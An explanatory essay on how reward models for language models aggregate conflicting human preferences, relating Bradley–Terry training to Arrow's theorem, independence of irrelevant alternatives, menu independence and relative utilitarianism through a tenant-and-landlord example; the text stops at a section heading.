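# Combining conflicting preferences in reward models when the available outputs change

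## What a reward model combines, and which outputs count as available

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a possible response from an AI system and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers fit the scoring rule to human judgements, mostly of the form "this response is better than that one", rather than writing it by hand. They then train a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) to produce responses with high scores. The people who supply the judgements often disagree, and so do the people the system will serve. Economists call combining conflicting judgements into one verdict "preference aggregation". They have long known that, awkwardly, the verdict on two options may depend on a third option that nobody can choose. For a language model, the third option might be a response that a safety filter blocks or that local law forbids.

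### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this training procedure, RLHF for short, into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Then they tune the language model against the reward model. By 2026, RLHF had become one stage of a longer process that also includes imitating good examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF matters most where answers can't be checked this way, such as in choosing a tone or handling a contested question.

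OpenAI set the pattern with its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and the researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Lambert points out that the chosen response only had to be better than the alternatives the annotator saw, and that both responses may be wrong.

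To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

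The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

as small as possible on average over all the comparisons. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is about 1.31, and the fitting procedure moves the two scores in the other direction. The recipe has aged well: the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses the same formula, on top of a language model with 72 billion parameters.

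In the last step the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts $D$, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this would drive the model towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

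Here $\pi$ is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. A larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses $1/\beta$ where this formula has $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ there lets the model move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.) If the optimiser finds the exact optimum, the tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

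Suppose the data contain only two responses to some prompt, and 70 per cent of annotators prefer the first. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.7, which makes the gap $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every annotator wavered and picked the first response seven times in ten, so the scores don't distinguish a divided population from an uncertain one. How often the tuned model gives the response preferred by the other 30 per cent depends on $\beta$. If the starting model was equally likely to give either response, then at $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives the first one 70 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the first about 4,800 times as often as the second. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that aggregation errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the tuned model's behaviour.

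### Whose disagreements the score settles

Annotators have the most direct influence because they make the comparisons. On the InstructGPT project they were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons went to a single annotator, so the data usually don't show whether a second person would have disagreed.

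The deploying organisation also influences the labels by writing the labelling instructions and deciding hard cases. The InstructGPT paper reports that the model took on the researchers' preferences along with the annotators'. Users supply many of the prompts, but they include groups with different interests. A business that builds a product on the model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

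People who never use the product also have a stake in what it outputs. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls a preference "nosy" when it concerns what other people receive, such as the wish that nobody should see instructions for building a bomb. Such wishes are common in this field and are a reason to ask people other than paying customers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) accordingly distinguishes the stakeholder population, meaning everyone the system affects, from the much smaller group whom developers ask.

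Some projects have tried to widen that group. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) developed a process for including public input in training a language model. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to prompts on which opinions differ. OpenAI turned the results into proposals for its written rules of model behaviour. After internal review, the company decided to adopt some, defer others and set the rest aside.

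*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also published the same participants' criteria for a good response, some of which conflict in ways that more careful labelling would not remove. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was to give arguments on both sides so that the user could decide, and another was to set out the positives and negatives and then reach a conclusion. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

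A reward model has to settle conflicting preferences because its input includes the prompt and the response but not the identity of the judge. If one annotator ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, the model's scores for A and B can match one annotator's ranking or be tied, which matches neither. Standard training treats the conflict as noise around a shared truth. Halpern and colleagues argue that where there is no such truth, fitting the reward model is itself a way of aggregating preferences. Conitzer and colleagues describe the usual way of doing this as opaque or flawed.

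Developers could instead build different models for different groups, or let users adjust the one they have. This only partly helps. The InstructGPT paper notes that one group's model still affects people outside the group. Somebody also has to choose the default, and OpenAI concedes that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone.

### The setting, the comparison pool and the menu

Before combining preferences, we have to specify the alternatives they compare. These are less obvious for a language model than for an election. Conitzer and colleagues observe that the alternatives might be all possible responses to a prompt or only the few shown to an annotator. Three sets of alternatives are relevant here, and an example helps to distinguish them.

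A tenant tells an assistant that the landlord has ignored a broken boiler for weeks, and asks what to do. The assistant might draft a polite reminder, draft a formal letter demanding a repair by a fixed date, or advise the tenant to stop paying rent until the boiler works.

The *setting* is the fixed set of all possible responses, whether or not the assistant could give them today. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses "possible" to mean conceivable, as opposed to feasible in a given situation. The reminder, the letter and the advice to withhold rent all belong to the setting, as do countless replies that no model has written yet.

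The *comparison pool* is the distribution of responses from which annotators are shown samples. Developers shape it, on purpose or by accident. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from early versions of the model trained only by imitation, and some used responses from later versions. For the 2025 survey, OpenAI had a model list different points of view on the ideal answer and write a response from each. The researchers then drew four of these at random for every prompt. This pool probably contains more dissenting responses than OpenAI's products would ordinarily give. The pool's make-up matters because, under Bradley–Terry training, a response's score reflects how often people prefer it to others drawn from the pool. *Aggregation* warns that a labelling process that oversamples long or controversial responses changes the implicit aggregation rule.

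The pool of compared responses also doesn't have to come from the model that developers are tuning. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses separate symbols for the model that wrote the compared responses and the model from which tuning starts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses no new human labels and scores the new model's responses with an existing public reward model. That reward model learned from comparisons of responses written by other models.

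Every setting includes a *menu*, the set of responses the assistant can give in a particular situation. The menu and the comparison pool may each contain responses that the other lacks. For example, annotators may have judged advice to withhold rent that the finished assistant will never give, but never seen the reply it does give.

### Why the menu changes

Tuning alone does not make any response strictly unavailable, because in the formula for the tuned model, any response that starts with a nonzero probability keeps one, however small. Responses become unavailable for other reasons, or become so rare that they are effectively unavailable.

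Some chatbots use filters that block certain words during generation, so they cannot produce any response containing those words. Refusal rules similarly exclude responses on certain topics, and these rules change over time. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, which has evolved substantially since the first version in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. A business customer can further limit the available outputs with standing instructions that the user never sees, for example by confining the assistant to questions about the business's products.

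Other limits come from the assistant's tools and the user's location rather than from caution. An assistant can report that it has booked a plumber only if it has a tool for booking one. Advice to withhold rent may be sound in one country but could get a tenant evicted in another, because the law differs.

Chance also affects which outputs are available. In best-of-N sampling, the system writes N responses to a prompt, which form the menu. The reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Two tenants who ask the same question may get different menus because the system happened to draft the formal letter for one and not the other. Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the more expensive versions of commercial chatbots.

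### Two questions about unavailable responses

Suppose the assistant operates in a country where withholding rent is risky, and the company forbids the assistant from recommending it. Only the reminder and the letter are still available, and the people whose views count are about evenly split between them.

It is debatable whether preferences about an unavailable response should affect the choice between available ones. Suppose those who favour the letter think it only slightly better than the reminder, and think withholding rent far worse than either. Those who favour the reminder think the letter almost as reckless as withholding rent. This seems to favour sending the reminder, because its supporters have more at stake. If the camps swapped attitudes, so that the letter's supporters thought the reminder nearly as bad as the forbidden advice, the case would favour the letter. Yet the available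 responses and everyone's ranking of them would be the same, and only the comparisons with the forbidden advice would have changed. One argument for using such comparisons is that they are evidence of how much each side minds. The objection is that they let opinions about advice the tenant can never receive determine the advice the tenant does receive, and they give annotators a reason to exaggerate.

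The other question is whether withdrawing a response should change the ranking of those that remain, if everyone's preferences stay the same. While the advice to withhold rent is on offer, the letter is the middle course, and people looking for a fair compromise might rank it above the reminder. Once the company withdraws that advice, the letter becomes the most confrontational option, and the same people might rank the reminder first. Peitler and Schlag think it plausible that judgements of fairness depend in this way on what is feasible. A practical worry is that a safety team that blocks one response may then also change the choice between two others that it never looked at.

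Peitler and Schlag use *independence of irrelevant alternatives* to mean that the evaluation of a menu does not depend on individuals' preferences about anything outside it. They use *menu independence* to mean that removing alternatives from the menu does not change the collective ranking of the rest. A rule can satisfy either condition without the other. Arrow's impossibility theorem, the founding result of the field, assumes both.

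Developers who train a reward model in the usual way take a position on both questions, whether or not they have considered them. The trained model scores each response without information about which others are available, so blocking the advice to withhold rent does not change the scores of the letter and the reminder. But if that advice was in the comparison pool, people's opinions of it helped set those two scores and still affect them after the company bans it.

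## 1950 to 1993: Arrow's theorem and its unstated assumption about menus

Kenneth Arrow's 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, contains the theorem behind both questions about unavailable responses. Arrow wanted to know which procedures could turn people's rankings of some alternatives into one collective ranking, whatever those rankings were. He proved that no procedure can do this while meeting a few conditions that each seem mild on their own. One of these conditions concerns opinions about unavailable alternatives. The theorem also depends on a condition that Arrow did not list, about what happens when the menu of available alternatives changes.

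### A majority that goes in a circle

Suppose three people have to agree on what the assistant should tell the tenant with the broken boiler. They rank the responses from best to worst:

- Ana: reminder, letter, withhold rent
- Ben: letter, withhold rent, reminder
- Cleo: withhold rent, reminder, letter

Ana and Cleo prefer the reminder to the letter. Ana and Ben prefer the letter to withholding rent. Ben and Cleo prefer withholding rent to the reminder. So whatever the assistant recommends, two of the three prefer one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with the same pattern of rankings.

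The circle depends on Cleo ranking the middle course last. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people always gives a proper ranking if each person has a favourite point on the scale from mild to firm and likes responses less the further they are from it on either side. Arrow did not want to assume that preferences are this orderly.

### Arrow's conditions and why they clash

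Arrow fixed a set of alternatives and a group of people, each with a ranking that may contain ties. He used only the order of the alternatives, not how strongly anyone felt, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In the form now standard, his theorem concerns five conditions on an aggregation rule:

- The rule gives a result for every possible preference profile. (Three alternatives allow 13 rankings with ties, so three people can produce 2,197 profiles.)
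- The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, so does the collective ranking. This is unanimity.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- If every individual ranks $x$ and $y$ the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ is the same in both. This is binary IIA.

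With three or more alternatives and at least two people, no rule meets all five. Majority voting meets every condition except the second.

The reason is that binary IIA makes the rule rank each pair of alternatives separately, while the second condition requires these pairwise rankings to be consistent with one another. A group is "decisive" if the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ whenever all the group's members do, whatever other people think. Unanimity makes the group of Ana, Ben and Cleo decisive. The proof shows that smaller and smaller groups within it are also decisive, down to a single person.

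The proof first shows that a group that can win against everyone else on one pair can do so on every pair. Suppose a group gets the reminder ranked above the letter although everyone outside it disagrees. In another profile, the group ranks the reminder first, the letter second and withholding rent third, while everyone else ranks the letter first. The collective ranking puts the reminder above the letter because the group wins on that pair, and the letter above withholding rent by unanimity. It must therefore put the reminder above withholding rent. The outsiders could have ranked those two either way, so by binary IIA the group is decisive on that pair too. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

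Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive together in the circle. Both prefer the letter to withholding rent, so the collective ranking puts the letter above withholding rent. If it also puts the reminder above withholding rent, Ana gets her way against the other two. If it doesn't, withholding rent is at least level with the reminder, so the letter is above the reminder and Ben gets his way against the other two. Either way, one person has won alone on some pair, and so is a dictator. A similar profile, in which Cleo shares Ben's ranking, shrinks the decisive group from three people to two, or directly to Ana. Sakamoto and Tadenuma (2024), in *Independent Decisiveness, Dictatorship, and Inter-menu Consistency*, call the two steps the field expansion and group contraction lemmas, and credit them to the economist Amartya Sen.

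Accepting an occasional circle isn't an attractive solution. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved that any rule meeting the other four conditions produces, for some profile, a circle that includes every alternative. The rule then has no undisputed winner to choose, because no alternative ranks above the circle.

### What Arrow's own condition covers

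Livson and Prokopenko call binary IIA simply "Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives", as do most expositions of the theorem. Arrow's own Condition 3 instead concerns what society chooses from a menu $S$. If each person ranks the alternatives in $S$ the same way in two profiles, society must choose the same alternatives from $S$ in both. The choice can still depend on people's opinions about anything on the menu.

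The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader were all on the ballot in the American presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln should presumably have no bearing on whether society preferred Gore to Bush, and both versions of the condition exclude them. Binary IIA also excludes voters' opinions of Nader, but Arrow's own condition allows them to count when all three men are on the menu.

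Arrow got from his version to the stronger one by an assumption that he built into his definitions. He took society to have a single ranking of all alternatives, and to choose from any menu whatever stands highest in that ranking. Peitler and Schlag treat this as a further condition, menu independence. Write $x \succsim^{S,R} y$ to mean that the rule ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ when the menu is $S$ and the preference profile is $R$. Suppose $R$ and $R'$ contain the same individual rankings of $x$ and $y$, both of which are in $S$. Then

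$$x \succsim^{S,R} y \;\Leftrightarrow\; x \succsim^{\{x,y\},R} y \;\Leftrightarrow\; x \succsim^{\{x,y\},R'} y \;\Leftrightarrow\; x \succsim^{S,R'} y.$$

The first step uses menu independence to shrink the menu to the pair, and the last step uses it to restore the original menu. The middle step applies Arrow's IIA to the two-item menu. Together, the three steps amount to binary IIA. Without menu independence, only the middle step holds, and it covers only two-item menus.

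Arrow first justified requiring one ranking by arguing that collective choice would otherwise not be rational. In the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963), he argued instead that the outcome shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. With the three rankings above, majority voting fails this test. If the group compares the reminder with the letter and then the winner with withholding rent, it ends up withholding rent. If it starts with withholding rent against the reminder, it ends up with the letter. This second argument doesn't require a full ranking. It is enough that a group that strictly prefers A to B and B to C also strictly prefers A to C. But Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing Arrow's conditions only this far yields rules under which some of the voters decide the outcome whenever they all agree, and each of them has a veto.

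Arrow's reasons for ignoring unavailable alternatives are weaker. One was that nobody could observe preferences about them. That may hold in economics, but it doesn't hold for reward models, because annotators routinely compare responses that the finished assistant will never give. Another was an example in which a candidate dies after the voters have filled in their ballots. Arrow thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But in this example only the menu of candidates changes, while the voters' preferences stay the same.

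Arrow made a similar slip with a club that awards 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. Two members rank four candidates $x, y, z, w$, and a third ranks them $z, w, x, y$. Candidate $x$ wins with 10 points to 8 for $z$. If the club removes $y$, whom all three members rank below $x$, and counts again with 3, 2 and 1 points, $x$ and $z$ tie on 7. Arrow offered this as a failure of his independence condition. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, reply that his condition compares different preferences on the same menu, while this example changes only the menu. The philosopher Bengt Hansson had already argued in 1973 that Arrow confused his condition with another, though not everyone accepts the charge.

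### Sen's apple

Menu independence seems sensible because choices that violate it can look confused. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of someone who picks apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, thought the confusion lay in the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. In his best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a dinner guest takes an apple from a fruit basket if there are two, but takes nothing if only one is left, because taking the last one would be rude. Let $x$ be taking nothing, $y$ taking a particular apple and $z$ taking the other. She chooses $x$ from $\{x,y\}$ and $y$ from $\{x,y,z\}$, as the brownie eater does, and her choices make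 sense to anyone who knows her manners.

In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. He would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would have learned something about his host from the extra option.

Bossert and Suzumura tried to reconcile the apple case with the standard theory of rational choice. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a menu and an item that one may not choose from it. A person is rational if one stable preference explains all their choices among the permitted items. The guest always prefers an apple to nothing, and her only forbidden pair is the one-apple menu and its apple. This works, but much of Sen's point remains, because an observer has to know the norm before judging the choices.

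The same device applies to the compromise-seekers from the boiler example, who might hold a norm against giving the most confrontational response available. Once the company bans advice to withhold rent, the letter becomes the most confrontational response left, so the norm rules it out. A standard reward model could not apply this norm because its scores do not depend on the menu.

### Dropping menu independence while keeping binary IIA

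Giving up the hidden assumption about menus does not avoid Arrow's impossibility as long as binary IIA is kept. The proof above never changes the menu, so it applies separately to each menu of three or more alternatives and shows that each one has a dictator.

Sen's own theorem is stronger, because it doesn't assume that society ranks the alternatives on a menu. Sakamoto and Tadenuma list its three conditions. The rule must choose something from every menu, and it must never choose an alternative if everyone prefers another one on the menu. The third condition, "independent decisiveness", replaces binary IIA. Suppose everyone in a group prefers $x$ to $y$ and, for each way the people outside the group might rank those two, some pattern of opinion about other alternatives would lead the rule to choose $x$ and reject $y$. Then the rule must reject $y$ whenever the whole group prefers $x$ to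 $y$, whatever anybody thinks of the other alternatives. On any menu of three or more alternatives, a rule that meets all three conditions always chooses from among one particular person's favourites.

This person need not be the same for every menu. If a company blocks one of four responses, control over the choice could pass from Ana to Ben. Sakamoto and Tadenuma show that a single dictator for all menus requires a further condition connecting choices on different menus. They add that a separate dictator for each menu can be quite reasonable, as when a society leaves health policy to its best health expert and transport policy to its best transport expert. That defence is weaker for a chatbot, where the menus are all answers to the same prompt. The impossibility does not arise on menus of two, because simple majority voting meets all three conditions.

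Kretz and Puppe object that Sen's third condition is very different from Arrow's own, and that it brings back some of the insensitivity to context that Sen meant to remove. The objection seems right. Sen showed that dropping menu independence is not enough to make Arrow's conditions compatible with an acceptable rule, but he used a pairwise condition that Arrow never stated.

Peitler and Schlag know of no paper before Sen's that points out the assumption about menus. But Kretz and Puppe trace the central observation, that a rule can satisfy Arrow's IIA and still give a different result when the menu changes, to an earlier article that Sen published in 1977.

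### What room Arrow's own condition leaves

Kretz and Puppe argue that Arrow's IIA is weak by itself and that the requirement to choose consistently across menus is mostly responsible for his impossibility result. They illustrate this with Borda's rule, which awards points by position and resembles ordinary reward-model training. The rule can be applied to the boiler example with seven people, two of whom share Ana's ranking, three Ben's and two Cleo's. Each response gets 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. The letter gets 8 points, withholding rent 7 and the reminder 6, so the assistant sends the letter.

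Then the company bans advice to withhold rent. It can count again using only the two remaining responses. Four people prefer the reminder and three the letter, so the reminder wins. The ban has reversed the choice, which violates menu independence. Arrow's IIA holds, because the new count does not depend on what anyone thinks of the banned advice.

The alternative is to keep the old totals, so that the letter still beats the reminder by 8 to 6. This satisfies menu independence. But suppose the three people with Ben's ranking had put withholding rent last instead of second. The reminder would have scored 9 and the letter 8, so the assistant would send the reminder. This violates Arrow's IIA, because none of the seven would have changed their mind about the reminder and the letter, and withholding rent is banned anyway.

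Recounting for each menu therefore shows that Arrow's IIA and unanimity are compatible without a dictator. However, the winner can then change with the menu, and there are limits to how far this can be reduced. According to Sakamoto and Tadenuma, work from the 1970s and 1980s had already found similar impossibilities for rules that must meet certain consistency conditions across menus.

Kretz and Puppe looked more closely at which consistency conditions lead to impossibility results. In their framework, each person states which items they would choose from each menu and need not have a ranking. Whether society may choose $x$ from a menu can depend only on who would choose $x$ from that menu, and extra support for $x$ can never count against it. This requirement is stronger than Arrow's IIA, so their impossibility results don't automatically hold under IIA.

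Two natural requirements relate choices from different menus. Under contraction, an item chosen from a menu must still be chosen if other items are removed. Under expansion, an item chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the two combined. Together, these requirements lead to dictatorship. With four or more alternatives, expansion alone gives one person control of every menu except the full set. If expansion is replaced with a condition that, combined with contraction, makes the result independent of the path taken, a group can rule instead, and society accepts anything that at least one member of the group would choose. Giving everyone equal influence requires including everyone in the group, and the rule would then accept nearly every response to a divisive prompt.

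Giving up consistency across menus altogether allows quota rules, which accept any item that enough people would choose. The quota has to be low, or there may be no acceptable item. If 100 people each choose at least one of three responses, some response must get at least 34 votes, but none is guaranteed 35. Several responses can meet a quota that low, so the assistant would still need a way to pick one. Approval voting accepts only the item or items that the largest number of people would choose. This leaves fewer responses but breaks contraction. In the circle, each response is one person's first choice, so all three tie. If the letter is removed, withholding rent beats the reminder by two votes to one, so the reminder is no longer acceptable, although it was on the longer menu.

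### Three conditions under one name

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" has yet another meaning in the study of choice, where it refers to a condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce was describing how likely someone is to pick each item on a menu. If $P_S(x)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ from menu $S$, his condition is that

$$\frac{P_S(x)}{P_S(y)} = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_T(y)}$$

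for all menus $S$ and $T$ that contain both items, provided the probabilities aren't zero.

| Condition | What changes | What stays fixed | What must stay the same as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's IIA | People's preferences about alternatives off the menu | The menu, and preferences about what is on it | The collective evaluation of the menu |
| Menu independence | The menu | Everyone's preferences | The collective ranking of the alternatives that remain |
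| Luce's condition | The menu | The person or population choosing | The ratio of the probabilities of choosing two alternatives |

Confusing these conditions leads to mistakes. A developer might switch on a safety filter, find that the remaining responses keep their order, and conclude that opinions about the blocked response have no influence. That test only checks menu independence, which a reward model with fixed scores always satisfies. To test for Arrow's IIA, the developer would have to change the annotators' judgements of the blocked response, retrain the model, and check whether the order of the other responses changes. A developer might also see a ban reverse a choice and wrongly conclude that opinions about the banned response were counted. Recounting the seven rankings reversed the choice because the recount left those opinions out.

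A rule that combines preferences separately for each menu can satisfy Arrow's IIA without satisfying binary IIA, in which case Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. Peitler and Schlag can therefore look for acceptable rules by weakening either Arrow's IIA or menu independence while keeping the other.

A system can meet Luce's condition without meeting Arrow's. If a filter removes one response and the system scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, their ratios don't change, so Luce's condition holds. But those probabilities may still reflect what annotators thought of the removed response.

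Luce's condition can also fail when everyone chooses consistently. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 would pick the reminder, 30 the letter and 10 withholding rent, and that all 10 in the last group rank the letter second. If withholding rent is no longer an option, the split between the reminder and the letter becomes 60 to 40. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, although no one's ranking has changed and the reminder is still ahead. Training methods that assume Luce's condition treat this ratio as fixed, which becomes a serious problem when the lists shown to annotators contain near-duplicates.

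## 1955 to 2021: Strength of preference and the choice of a common scale

Arrow used only the order in which people rank the alternatives, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. From the 1950s, economists tried to bring strength of preference back in. They needed a common scale to add up the strengths of different people's preferences, and the result depended on which alternatives set that scale.

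### Measuring strength with lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, measured strength of preference in the 1940s by asking what risks a person would accept. Suppose Dev slightly prefers the formal letter to the polite reminder, and thinks both are far better than advice to withhold rent. If he is indifferent between getting the reminder for certain and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of the letter and a 10 per cent chance of the advice to withhold rent, we can give the letter a utility of 1, the reminder 0.9 and the advice 0. Ella prefers the reminder and thinks the letter is almost as reckless as the advice to withhold rent. For her, the letter is as good as a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of the reminder and a 90 per cent chance of that advice, so her utilities are 1 for the reminder, 0.1 for the letter and 0 for the advice.

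Numbers like these exist for anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet three conditions. The person can rank all lotteries, the ranking has no sudden jumps as the probabilities change, and mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion never reverses the preference between them. Such a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

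Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Dev's could just as well be 25, 24 and 15, because any $a + b\,u$ with $b > 0$ describes the same preferences. Only the ratios between gaps are meaningful. For Dev, the gap from the reminder up to the letter is a ninth of the gap from withholding rent up to the reminder.

This causes no problem until someone adds Dev's utilities to Ella's. With the numbers above, the reminder beats the letter by 1.9 to 1.1. If we multiply all of Dev's utilities by 10, which doesn't change Dev's preferences, the letter wins by 10.1 to 10.

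### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless found an argument for adding. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, it took economists some time to recognise how much his work had changed their field. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three assumptions, given here in the version of Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*:

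- Each individual's preferences among lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The collective preferences meet them too.
- If everyone likes lottery $p$ at least as much as lottery $q$, so does the collective, and it strictly prefers $p$ if anyone does.

It follows that the collective utility $v_0$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$v_0(p) = \sum_{i} w_i\, v_i(p) + c.$$

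To see why, suppose two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the collective must be too. The collective utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two. The same is true of the collective, since it also maximises expected utility. The function that turns individual utilities into the collective one must therefore preserve averages, including weighted averages when the odds are unequal, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does so.

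The theorem does not give the weights. Multiplying Dev's utilities by 10 and dividing his weight by 10 leaves the collective ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the scales. Even with fixed scales, the weights are unique only if, for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. This condition fails whenever two people have identical preferences.

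The theorem also allows Dev's weight to change whenever Ella changes her mind. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, objected that this left the formula "basically meaningless". Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, makes the same objection to later theorems of this kind.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's sum is utilitarian. The vNM conditions restrict how a person ranks lotteries, and other numbers, such as the squares of Dev's expected utilities, represent his ranking equally well. If the squares were the true measure of Dev's well-being, the collective would not be adding up well-being. Karni and Weymark accept this point but still use vNM utilities, which they call a moral judgement about which gains should count as equal.

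### Why two alternatives are not enough

Requiring every individual to have vNM preferences is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Peitler and Schlag list several proofs of this, starting with one Sen published in 1970.

When the reminder and the letter are the only options, everyone who prefers one gives it 1 and the other 0, so Dev's mild preference and Ella's strong one look the same. Only their comparisons with withholding rent show the difference in strength, and binary IIA rules out using those comparisons.

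Dhillon and Mertens open their abstract with a quotation that concludes from this that independence of irrelevant alternatives must be dropped. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example. One person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and $\alpha$, and another's are 0, 1 and $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Arrow's condition requires the collective ranking to be the same for every $\alpha$. Yet it seems reasonable to rank the third option last when $\alpha$ is close to 0, since both people find it barely better than their worst option, and first when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

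### Relative utilitarianism

Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions just enough to allow this. As Dhillon and Mertens describe it, the main change is to stop requiring that collective preferences ignore variations in intensity. They proved that only one rule meets their weakened conditions. It rescales each person's vNM utilities so that the worst alternative in a fixed set $B$ gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adds them up:

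$$W(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - \min_B u_i}{\max_B u_i - \min_B u_i}.$$

They called the rule relative utilitarianism. In Brandl's example, the third option scores $2\alpha$ and the others score 1 each, so the third option moves from last place to first as $\alpha$ rises above one half.

In place of Arrow's condition they used "independence of redundant alternatives". An alternative is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same other alternative, or the same lottery among the others. Suppose the assistant could also send a toned-down letter, which Dev and Ella both think is as good as a coin toss between the reminder and the original letter. The toned-down letter is then redundant. If both later think it is as good as a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of the original letter and a 25 per cent chance of the reminder, it is still redundant, and the condition requires the ranking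 of the other three responses to stay the same.

The condition no longer applies if Ella comes to like the toned-down letter more and Dev doesn't, because then no single lottery matches both opinions. The rule would still rank the other three responses as before, so long as Ella rated the letter between her best and worst responses. Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, turns this property into a condition called "independence of inessential expansions", which says that adding alternatives nobody finds better than their current best or worse than their current worst doesn't change how the existing ones are ranked. He offers little moral defence of it and says its main justification is convenience.

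Peitler and Schlag point out that Dhillon and Mertens's result gives no formula when some individuals have identical or exactly opposed preferences, as would be normal among the users of a chatbot.

### How the set fixes the weights

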